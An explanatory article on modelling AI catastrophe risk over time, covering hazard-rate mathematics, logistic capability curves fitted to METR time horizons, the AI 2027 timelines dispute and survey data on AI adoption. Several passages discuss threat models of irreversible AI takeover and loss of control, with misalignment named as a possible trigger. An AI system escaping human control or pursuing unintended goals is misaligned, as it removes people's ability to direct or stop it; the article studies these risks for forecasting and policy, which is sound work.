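# Modelling AI risk over time from capability growth, adoption and mitigation

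## What does it mean to give AI risk a rate that changes over time?

In a time-varying model of AI risk, the modeller sets a rate of danger for each moment and adds it up over a chosen period to get a probability of catastrophe. The rate changes as AI systems become more capable, as the economy comes to depend on them and as safety work removes some of the danger. Forecasts of AI catastrophe usually give a single number instead, such as a 10 percent chance that AI causes human extinction. Actuaries have long used time-varying rates to model deaths, as engineers have to model machine failures. Economists now apply them to proposals for slowing AI development.

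### Why "10 percent" is incomplete

A probability of catastrophe needs an event and a period, and many published figures lack one or the other. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The question didn't specify a period. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. Some may have been thinking of the next twenty years and others of the next thousand, and we can't tell which from their answers.

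Personal estimates also differ in which event they refer to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates ranging from below 0.01 percent (AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9 percent (computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy). In such lists, "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general, so part of the spread may come from people defining the word differently.

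The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the things people mean by p(doom), the popular shorthand for these numbers: death from AI within 5 to 10 years, within 80 to 200 years, or shortly after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking). One commenter on the essay points out that someone who doubts that current language models will lead to AGI, but expects AGI to be hard to control, can consistently give a low figure for 2030 and a high one for 2100. Another objects that the usual number treats the risk as fixed and leaves out what people do to reduce it.

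Estimates of "the risk from AI" vary widely with the event and the period, so careful surveys specify both. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from a panel of AI experts who answered in May and June 2026. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years, the median expert gave 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100, assuming rapid AI progress up to 2030. Assuming slow progress, the figures were 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. For a much milder event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, the median was 62 percent by 2050.

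### From a rate to a probability

The hazard rate, or risk intensity, usually written λ(t), is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at time t, given that it has not happened yet. Because of that condition, the hazard can be high even when few events occur. For example, few people die at the age of 105 because few live that long, but those who do have a very high chance of dying within the year. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, likewise defines the hazard as the instantaneous event rate for an individual who has already survived to time t.

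Getting from this rate to a probability takes a few lines. Cut the period into many short intervals, each of length Δt. In the interval that starts at time t₁, the chance of catastrophe is about λ(t₁)Δt, so the chance of getting through it is about 1 − λ(t₁)Δt. To survive the whole period the world must get through every interval, so the chances multiply:

S ≈ (1 − λ(t₁)Δt) × (1 − λ(t₂)Δt) × … × (1 − λ(tₙ)Δt)

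This step does not require the intervals to be independent of one another, since each factor is already conditional on survival up to that point. Now, for any small number x, 1 − x is very nearly e^(−x). Put that in for each factor, and the exponents add:

S ≈ e^(−[λ(t₁)Δt + λ(t₂)Δt + … + λ(tₙ)Δt])

As the intervals shrink, the approximation becomes exact and the sum in the brackets becomes the area under the hazard curve. That area is the cumulative hazard:

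H = ∫ λ(t) dt

The survival probability is therefore S = e^(−H). The cumulative probability, meaning the chance that the catastrophe happens at some point in the period, is the remainder:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

In an example from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a hazard of 0.01 a month, held for a year, adds up to H = 0.12. The probability of a catastrophe, P, is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Simple addition would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe in December is possible only if none happened between January and November. The difference hardly matters over one year, but over ten years at the same rate H is 1.2 and P is about 70 percent, while addition would give an impossible 120 percent.

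The formula can be inverted to calculate cumulative hazard from risk, as H = −ln(1 − P). This conversion is useful before comparing policies, because safety work that removes the same fraction of the hazard reduces the risk by a smaller proportion when the starting risk is high. For example, a 75 percent risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Halving that hazard lowers the risk to 50 percent, a drop of one third. Halving the hazard behind a 10 percent risk lowers it to 5.1 percent, a drop of about half.

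### A hazard rate is not a probability

A hazard is measured per unit of time, like a speed, so a rate of 0.01 a month is the same as 0.12 a year or about 0.00033 a day. *Do Insect Populations Die at Constant Rates as They Become Older?*, a study of insect mortality at different temperatures, likewise treats the hazard as a rate because it counts deaths per interval of time.

Because a hazard is a rate rather than a probability, it can exceed 1. If a hazard of 2 a year holds steady, the average wait for a catastrophe is six months, and the chance of one within the year is 1 − e^(−2), about 86 percent. At the end of the fastest development path in Gan's scenario, the hazard reaches 1.20 a month, or 14.4 a year. Even at that rate, the chance of getting through a single month without a catastrophe is about 30 percent.

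Some policy proposals already use rates. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that governments could require each leading AI company to incur less than 1 percent existential risk per month. Its worked example is a "takeoff" from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It puts the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent if this happens at full speed, in 18 months. Regulation might reduce that to around 40 percent.

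The formula connects the monthly limit to the total. With three companies at the frontier, the separate hazards add to about 0.03 a month, which over 18 months gives H = 0.54 and P of about 42 percent. This matches the total only roughly, because a regulated takeoff would probably last longer than 18 months. The same proposal cites the US aviation regulator's limit on catastrophic failures, which is one in a billion per flight-hour. One percent a month is about 14 in a million per hour, so it allows a far worse outcome at a rate some 14,000 times higher.

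### What the changing rate adds

Two paths can end at the same cumulative probability and still call for different decisions along the way. Suppose again that the 18-month takeoff carries a 75 percent risk. If the hazard is constant, it is 0.077 a month, and by month 15 there is a nearly 70 percent chance that the catastrophe has already happened. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which is about verifying limits on AI, instead puts three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. On that path, the chance by month 15 is only about 29 percent. A regulator who could act only from month 15 would usually be too late in the first case, but would still have most of the danger ahead in the second.

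Forecasts for several dates also imply a hazard path, though a fairly coarse one. The table below converts the expert panel's median forecasts under rapid progress into hazard rates, counting from mid-2026 and treating each date as the end of that year.

| Period ends | Cumulative probability | Cumulative hazard | Average hazard since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 0.010 | 0.0022 a year |
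| 2050 | 5% | 0.051 | 0.0021 a year |
| 2100 | 10% | 0.105 | 0.0011 a year |

On these numbers, the danger stays about level until the middle of the century and then halves. That is surprising for a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans by 2030, and it fits poorly with a model in which danger simply rises with capability. The experts may expect society to adapt. But the pattern is too weak to rely on, because the figures are round, each is the median of a group, and perhaps no single member of the panel expects this path.

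### What kind of event the formula fits

The derivation works for an event that happens at most once, has a definite date and is irreversible. Death, the original subject of survival analysis, meets these conditions, and so does human extinction. Other AI catastrophes fit them less well.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges in a footnote that it is hard to say exactly when an irreversible takeover has occurred, because AI systems would probably gain power in many steps. A late marker, such as a billion deaths, is easy to recognise but might come long after governments had lost the ability to intervene. An earlier marker, such as the moment when a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, is more useful but harder to agree on. If every takeover passes the early marker before the late one, the cumulative probability for the early marker must be at least as high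 at every date. A catastrophe made up of many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken institutions may have no natural date. A modeller can still pick a threshold, but the hazard rate then describes only the crossing of that threshold and leaves out the damage before and after it.

A different difficulty arises when society can recover from failures. *AI Evolution, Catastrophic Variants, and Cyclical Control*, an informal online essay, writes cumulative risk as 1 − exp(−∫λ(t)dt), a standard formula from survival analysis. In the essay, λ is the rate at which dangerous variants of AI emerge, and a second rate, μ, represents society's ability to regain control. The essay predicts repeated cycles of failure, regulation and relaxation. With these definitions, the formula gives the chance that at least one dangerous variant emerges. Calculating the chance that humanity fails to recover would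 require a separate estimate of how often recovery fails.

The same caution applies to the milder event in the expert survey, an accident that kills 50 people. Such an accident can happen more than once, so a 62 percent chance of at least one by 2050 does not determine whether to expect one or a dozen.

### Where the method comes from, and its general form for AI

The mathematics belongs to survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for an event to occur. Actuaries call the hazard the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate. The exponential formula is also used in other fields to calculate the chance of at least one event. For example, *A mathematical model and inference method for bacterial colonization in hospital units* uses it for the transmission of bacteria between patients.

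Medical statisticians usually estimate the hazard from data on many patients. Environmental economists adapted the idea to catastrophes that people might bring on themselves. Gan traces this work back to Cropper in 1976, through papers by Clarke and Reed, by Tsur and Zemel, and by Polasky and colleagues. In their models, the probability of catastrophe depends on a stock that a planner controls, such as pollution. Emitting more this year raises the hazard for as long as the pollution remains. The hazard therefore depends partly on policy, which is also what a modeller of AI risk wants.

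Gan applies the approach to AI, as do *Agreements Have a Clock* and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. All three papers appeared in November 2026 and set the risk of unrestrained development at 75 percent, the figure from the AI Futures Project's example. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that the figure is right.

Nobody can estimate the hazard of an AI takeover by counting past takeovers. The modeller has to build λ(t) out of the things that seem likely to drive it. Survival analysis offers a convenient way to do this, because its models often let influences multiply the hazard: a drug might halve a patient's rate of stroke, whatever that rate was before. A compound risk model, one that computes the hazard from capability, adoption and mitigation together, can follow the same pattern:

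λ(t) = λmax · C(t) · D(t) · (1 − M(t))

The capability index C(t) measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1 and often follows an S-shaped curve over time. The adoption level D(t) is the share of AI's possible deployment in the economy and infrastructure that has happened so far, and it typically rises and then levels off. Mitigation M(t) is the fraction of the hazard that safety research, safeguards and regulation remove. The hazard scale λmax is the hazard rate with full capability, full adoption and no mitigation.

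This equation is a common pattern, not an established theory with a single author. Modellers drop factors or change their form. Gan's model, for example, includes capability and safety knowledge but has no separate term for adoption. In the version above, C, D and M are numbers between 0 and 1 with no units. λmax is a rate, so modellers must specify whether it is per month or per year.

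## What does a logistic curve assume about AI capability, and can it be fitted?

The first factor in the compound risk model, the capability index C(t), must be specified as a function of time. A common choice is the logistic curve, which grows almost exponentially at first, is steepest at its midpoint and then levels off at a ceiling. This curve is hard to fit to AI because nobody has yet seen AI capability level off, and the early part of the curve contains very little information about the ceiling's height.

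### The equation

C(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

L is the ceiling, which C approaches but never reaches. The growth rate k sets how steeply the curve climbs, and is measured per year if t is in years. The midpoint t₀ is the date at which C is half of L.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so the 1 hardly matters and C(t) is approximately L·e^(k(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / k. With k = 0.5 per year, capability doubles about every 1.4 years. Long after the midpoint, the exponential term is close to zero and C(t) is close to L.

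The curve is also symmetric about its midpoint, so C(t₀ + s) + C(t₀ − s) = L for any s. With k = 0.5, the index passes 10 percent of its ceiling 4.4 years before the midpoint and 90 percent 4.4 years after it. A modeller who chooses this curve therefore assumes that the slowdown will take as long as the rise did, usually without any evidence about it.

Capability grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − C/L), which starts close to k, falls to k/2 at the midpoint and approaches zero near the ceiling.

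### Why modellers like it, and what it rules out

A logistic curve keeps the capability index between 0 and 1, so the hazard rate can never exceed λmax. An exponential curve would push the index past 1 and raise the hazard rate without limit. The logistic curve also needs only three parameters, or two if the modeller fixes L at 1. Its shape is believable too, because growth could feed on itself until chips, electricity or training data run short.

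A logistic curve assumes that proportional growth always falls, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. It therefore cannot represent a period in which AI speeds up AI research and doubling times shorten. A single curve also cannot represent a second wave of growth after a plateau, or a sudden jump when a new training method works. A modeller can combine several S-curves to allow for new waves, but each adds its own ceiling, growth rate and midpoint to estimate.

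### Early data cannot fix the ceiling

Two example curves have the same growth rate, k = 0.5 a year. One has a ceiling of 1 and a midpoint in year 8, and the other has a ceiling of 4 and a midpoint in year 10.8.

| Year | Ceiling 1, midpoint 8 | Ceiling 4, midpoint 10.8 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 0.119 | 0.129 | 1.08 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 0.333 | 1.24 |
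| 8 | 0.500 | 0.791 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 0.998 | 3.960 | 3.97 |

The curves differ by 8 percent in year 4, but their ceilings differ by a factor of four. This is possible because the early approximation depends on L and t₀ only through the product L·e^(−kt₀). Quadrupling the ceiling therefore has almost no effect on the early years if the midpoint also moves later by ln 4 / k, about 2.8 years. In those years, the curves differ only in how much their growth has slowed. In year 4, capability grows at a rate of 0.44 a year on the lower curve and 0.48 on the higher one, and measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to distinguish these rates.

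Fixing L at 1 only moves the uncertainty into the definition of "full capability" and into λmax, the hazard rate at that level. An index value of 0.12 today, for example, already depends on a judgment about how far AI can go.

### Two logistic curves that are easy to confuse

The best-known measurements of AI progress also involve a logistic curve, but its horizontal axis is the length of a task and not the date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has AI models attempt software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. For each model it then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to that human time:

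p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β)

Here T is the time a human takes to do the task, and β controls how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed on 80 percent of half-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended, a misreading that METR (2026) corrected in a January note on the method's limits. A model's success rate also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about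 a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Scores on an AI test can level off while capability keeps growing exponentially, so levelling scores do not show that progress is slowing, although many people have read them that way. To see this in the formula, suppose that a test consists of one-hour tasks, that β is 1 and that the best model's horizon doubles every four months indefinitely. When the horizon is 15 minutes, the score is 20 percent. Eight months later the horizon is one hour and the score is 50 percent. After another eight months the score is 80 percent, and after eight more it is 94 percent. The scores follow an exact logistic curve over calendar time, and they level off only because no model can score more than 100 percent. The time horizon has no maximum, so if it levelled off, that would be evidence of a slowdown.

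In practice, the task suite has too few long tasks to measure the most capable models well. METR has warned on its page since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite it used then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Statistical choices also matter more near the top of the suite. When METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, while those of early models changed less.

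### The trend in time horizons

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, puts it at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (doubling about every seven and a half months). It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

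That slowdown has not yet appeared. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. According to that report, the best recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months. The researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

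The growth rate is the most reliable part of this evidence. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included, and doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A modeller can therefore use these data to estimate the growth rate and, roughly, the current level, but not the ceiling.

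The trend also covers only some kinds of work. The November evaluation included tasks that call for judgment, and METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If that finding holds up, "AI capability" has at least two growth rates, and models of real-world danger may need to use the slower one.

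### Attempts to fit a sigmoid

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that a plateau fits the data about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve (also called a sigmoid) to the horizons of 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve's midpoint, where growth is steepest, fell on June 6, 2025, so by this fit growth had already begun to slow. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

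That comparison favours the sigmoid more than it should, as the three acknowledge. METR minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10 percent miss counts the same for every model. The sigmoid fit minimises errors in the horizon itself, so a 10 percent miss on a two-hour horizon counts about 13 million times as much as a 10 percent miss on a two-second one. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models.

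The fit also implies a low ceiling. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the fitted midpoint with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes near that point, its ceiling is at most about four and a half hours. Opus 4.6 passed that in the month the paper appeared. Even the bottom of its very wide interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling, although METR had revised its task suite in the meantime, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

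Ge and colleagues put more weight on a second model, which treats capability as the product of two technologies:

h = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

"Base" is the ability of the underlying language model, "reasoning" is the gain from training it to work through a problem in steps, and γ₁ and γ₂ are fitted weights. Each technology follows its own sigmoid, with a fitted midpoint of November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The paper includes a proof that a product of several staggered sigmoids grows roughly exponentially until the last of them flattens. As one technology matures, the next takes over, so the total looks like a single smooth trend. On this account, exponential growth continues only as long as new breakthroughs keep arriving.

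The two-part model forecast nearly the same horizons as METR's exponential until July 2026, and a plateau soon after. By Cotra's calculation, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours, or about half a work week, at the end of 2026. So horizons have overshot the exponential that Ge and colleagues thought too optimistic, and the plateau they projected has not arrived. This doesn't refute their more general idea, because they always allowed that a new breakthrough could extend the growth. But a model that can add another S-curve whenever growth continues will fit any history, and it is little help in forecasting the next five years.

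METR's researchers object to sigmoid fits because they have seen no slowing in the growth of horizons, and with only the left side of the curve to fit, small differences in the data produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, fits four shapes to METR's recent data. All four describe the past about equally well, which counts against confident forecasts of any kind. The table gives the average date at which each shape would reach a 50 percent horizon of one month and of 125 years. The longer horizon is one proposed threshold for fully automated coding.

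| Assumed growth of the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Faster than exponential (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would fit the other shapes less well than the exponential or a slightly faster power law. The author then refitted all four with the older data and again found that they fit about equally well. Either way, a simple logistic curve is hard to fit to the older data, because growth speeds up after a visible kink and a single logistic curve can only slow down. A modeller who wants to use one has to start it after the kink and treat whatever caused the speed-up as a one-off.

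### The dispute over the AI 2027 timelines model

Assuming ever-faster growth can dominate a forecast as much as assuming a ceiling. The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI 2027, came with a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Part of that model extrapolated METR's horizons at 80 percent success, starting from 15 minutes. Its forecasters gave roughly 40 percent probability to an exponential curve and about the same to a "superexponential" one, in which each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before.

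The physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what that rule implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that about 3.6, and so on. The total for infinitely many doublings is a geometric series:

4.5 + 4.5(0.9) + 4.5(0.9)² + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. Starting at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes adds about 36 doublings, but the curve completes those in 44 months and goes from 15 minutes to infinity in the last month. When a Reddit user ran the project's own simulation with the 15-nanosecond start, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The median was presumably so much later because the exponential runs need many years to complete the 36 extra doublings.

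The choice of target also makes little difference on the superexponential curve. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 1.5 months, and another, Eli Lifland, thought 10 years. At about 2,000 working hours a year, those thresholds are 10 and 16 doublings away from 15 minutes. Getting from the lower threshold to the higher one takes more than two years on the exponential curve, but less than eight months on the superexponential curve.

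titotal conceded that a curve that reaches infinity can still be a fair approximation over a short period, and the model switched to another method once the horizon passed the threshold. The main dispute was over the evidence for the 10 percent. The forecasters thought that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks should take less new skill than going from one day to two. titotal doubted this because language models learn from examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects. The forecasters also pointed to the recent speed-up, but that is equally consistent with a move from one exponential to a steeper one. Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication, accepted some of it and agreed to change the write-up.

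### Accelerating forecasts in 2026

The project has since moved away from relying on time horizons alone. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in August that people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and that this can lead to "vastly different predictions". They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time and 20 for full automation of coding, with the excess over 1 doubling every five months. The excess would therefore grow from 1 to 19 in 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. This method still assumes a shape for the trend, but its endpoint is less arbitrary than a time horizon of many years.

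The November evidence pointed to faster progress again. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's evaluators, who had unusual access to the company, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent. They now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

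Such an estimate matters for the logistic curve because, if AI is already speeding up AI research, proportional growth is rising with capability, whereas the curve's proportional growth rate, k(1 − C/L), falls as capability rises. The estimate is rough, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A feedback loop doesn't rule out a later ceiling, but a curve fitted to growth before the loop began would put the midpoint too late.

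Recent forecasts have mostly missed in that direction. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and within weeks she considered it much too low. The AI 2027 scenario looked too fast at first. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put actual progress at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace in February and about 75 percent in July. But by November, the project interpreted METR's estimate as putting AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario.

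### From a time horizon to an index

Even with a perfect forecast of time horizons, converting them into the number between 0 and 1 that the compound model uses would require judgment. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius, each of which is the same amount of extra heat. Without equal units, whether growth is exponential, steady or slowing depends partly on the scale. For example, the same horizons curve upwards when plotted in hours but form a straight line when plotted in logarithms.

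One simple conversion is C = h / (h + h*), where h* is the horizon that counts as half of full capability. If h grows exponentially, C follows an exact logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. The measured doubling time of 3.6 months gives a growth rate k of about 2.3 a year, far steeper than in the example above. The midpoint depends on h*, which the modeller has to choose. Starting from a horizon of 40 hours, an h* of one working month puts the index at 0.19 today and the midpoint about seven months away. With an h* of one working year, the index is 0.02 and the midpoint is 20 months away. Both curves fit every time horizon METR has measured, but their most dangerous periods would be more than a year apart.

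## What does a saturating adoption curve measure, and does danger depend on adoption?

The compound risk model multiplies capability by an adoption level, D(t), because AI can do more damage when more of the economy and infrastructure depends on it. The available data mostly count the firms or workers that use AI, which is a poor measure of how much authority AI systems have. The multiplication also implies that a model poses no danger until someone adopts it, which is hard to defend for a powerful model running inside its developer's laboratory.

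### Three adoption curves

The simplest curve is the saturating exponential:

D(t) = Dmax(1 − e^(−at))

Dmax is the ceiling, and a is the rate at which the remaining non-adopters take up the technology. The formula has the same form as P = 1 − e^(−H) because each non-adopter faces a constant hazard of adopting. Growth is fastest at the start, because that is when there are the most non-adopters, and slows from then on.

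The logistic curve assumes that adoption spreads by imitation. A non-adopter's chance of adopting at any moment is proportional to the share who have already adopted, so growth is slow at first, when there are few adopters to copy. The curve can't start from zero, because there would be no adopters to copy.

Frank Bass, a marketing scientist, combined the two causes in a 1969 model of sales of new consumer products:

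dD/dt = (p + q · D/Dmax)(Dmax − D)

Here p is the strength of outside influence, such as advertising or an order from head office, and q is the strength of imitation. Setting q to zero gives the saturating exponential, and setting p to zero gives the logistic curve. If q is larger than p, adoption speeds up at first and is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. Otherwise it slows from the start.

The table compares three curves that all have a ceiling of 100 percent and reach 50 percent in year 8. The logistic curve has a growth rate of 0.5 a year, and the Bass curve has p = 0.017 and q = 0.383.

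| Year | Saturating exponential | Logistic | Bass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 15.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 11.9% | 14.4% |
| 8 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 75% | 98.2% | 96.2% |

If everything else in the risk model stayed constant, the exponential would produce nearly three times as much cumulative hazard as the logistic curve in the first four years. After year 8 the order reverses. A modeller who picks the exponential for its simplicity therefore estimates that danger arrives earlier.

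Data on American businesses fit a slow-starting curve better than a saturating exponential. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 percent of businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, when the US Census Bureau first asked. Growth figures in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), imply about 5.7 percent a year later and 9.6 percent in September 2025. The share rose by 2 percentage points in the first year and almost 4 in the second, whereas a saturating exponential rises less each year than the year before.

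The ceiling of an adoption curve is as hard to find as that of a capability curve. In September 2025, an investment firm's chart of US Census Bureau data appeared to show AI use levelling off at around 12 percent among large companies. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) updated the chart a year later. By then the Bureau was asking a broader question, and the share of companies with at least 250 employees that reported using AI had risen from about 30 percent in February 2026 to 40.7 percent in October.

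### What the adoption figures count

That change of question shows how much D(t) can depend on a definition. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking about AI use "in producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function. Measured adoption rose from about 10 percent to 18 percent. A modeller who put those figures into the risk formula would have raised the hazard by 80 percent, although only the question had changed. The wording changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", and this may have affected the newest results.

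In the latest Census figures, reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), 25.0 percent of establishments use AI and 28.2 percent expect to within six months. Polls of workers usually give higher numbers. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports Gallup's results for the third quarter of 2026, and *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults that summer. Executives report still higher numbers in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

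| What counts as adoption | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| US employees who use AI at work daily | 16% | Kemp |
| US establishments that used AI in the past two weeks | 25% | Lichtenberg |
| US workers who use AI for work at least monthly | 45% | Lazer and colleagues |
| US employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | Kemp |
| Firms in four countries that actively use AI | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
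| US labour force employed at firms that use AI (November 2025) | 78% | Allen |

Much of the spread in adoption figures comes from what each survey counts. Allen points out that 95 percent of American firms have fewer than 50 employees but provide only 27 percent of jobs. Firms with at least 250 employees, which are the most likely to use AI, make up less than 1 percent of the total but provide 56 percent of jobs. Counting firms therefore gives a much lower figure than counting the people who work for them.

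All these figures measure breadth, or how many use AI at all. Measures of intensity are much lower. The executives in the four-country survey averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week, less than 4 percent of a 40-hour week. Among American workers, the 9 percent who save the most time with AI account for more than half of the hours saved.

Most firms that have adopted AI also use it for only a few kinds of work. In the detailed Census Bureau survey analysed in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least likely to involve AI. Only about one in ten of the businesses contacted responded, so these figures are uncertain.

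AI adoption is above average in some sectors where a failure could do great harm. In May 2026, 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI, compared with 19.8 percent of all businesses, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. In the information sector, which includes telecoms as well as publishing and software, 39.7 percent did. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 27.6 percent for health care and social assistance in early autumn, three points above the national figure.

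But these surveys count a hospital that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot the same as one that lets AI choose drug doses. To assess the risk to a power grid, we would need to know the share of operators who let AI recommend or carry out switching, which a question about "any business function" doesn't measure.

### Depth: context, access and authority

Deployment depth is how much authority and access AI has where people use it, and how much they depend on it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, propose a way to describe authority and access. They examine loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, and recommend that governments look at three things outside the model.

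One is the deployment context, meaning the task and its setting. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army poses much less risk than one that helps the army choose targets, though both count as military adoption. Another is the system's affordances, the means it has to act, such as internet access, an email account or the ability to run code. The last is its permissions, which determine how it may use those affordances. For example, a system might be allowed to read a social media site but not to post there.

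A malfunction in a high-stakes context is more likely to cause severe harm and to spread before anyone can respond. Deeper adoption therefore raises the chance that a malfunction becomes a catastrophe, even if the number of malfunctions stays the same.

Stix and colleagues expect competition to push companies and governments to give AI more access and authority. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has everything it needs to cause a loss of control except a trigger. The trigger could be misalignment (the system pursues goals its developers didn't intend) or an ordinary malfunction. They think it very likely that at least one of these will eventually occur.

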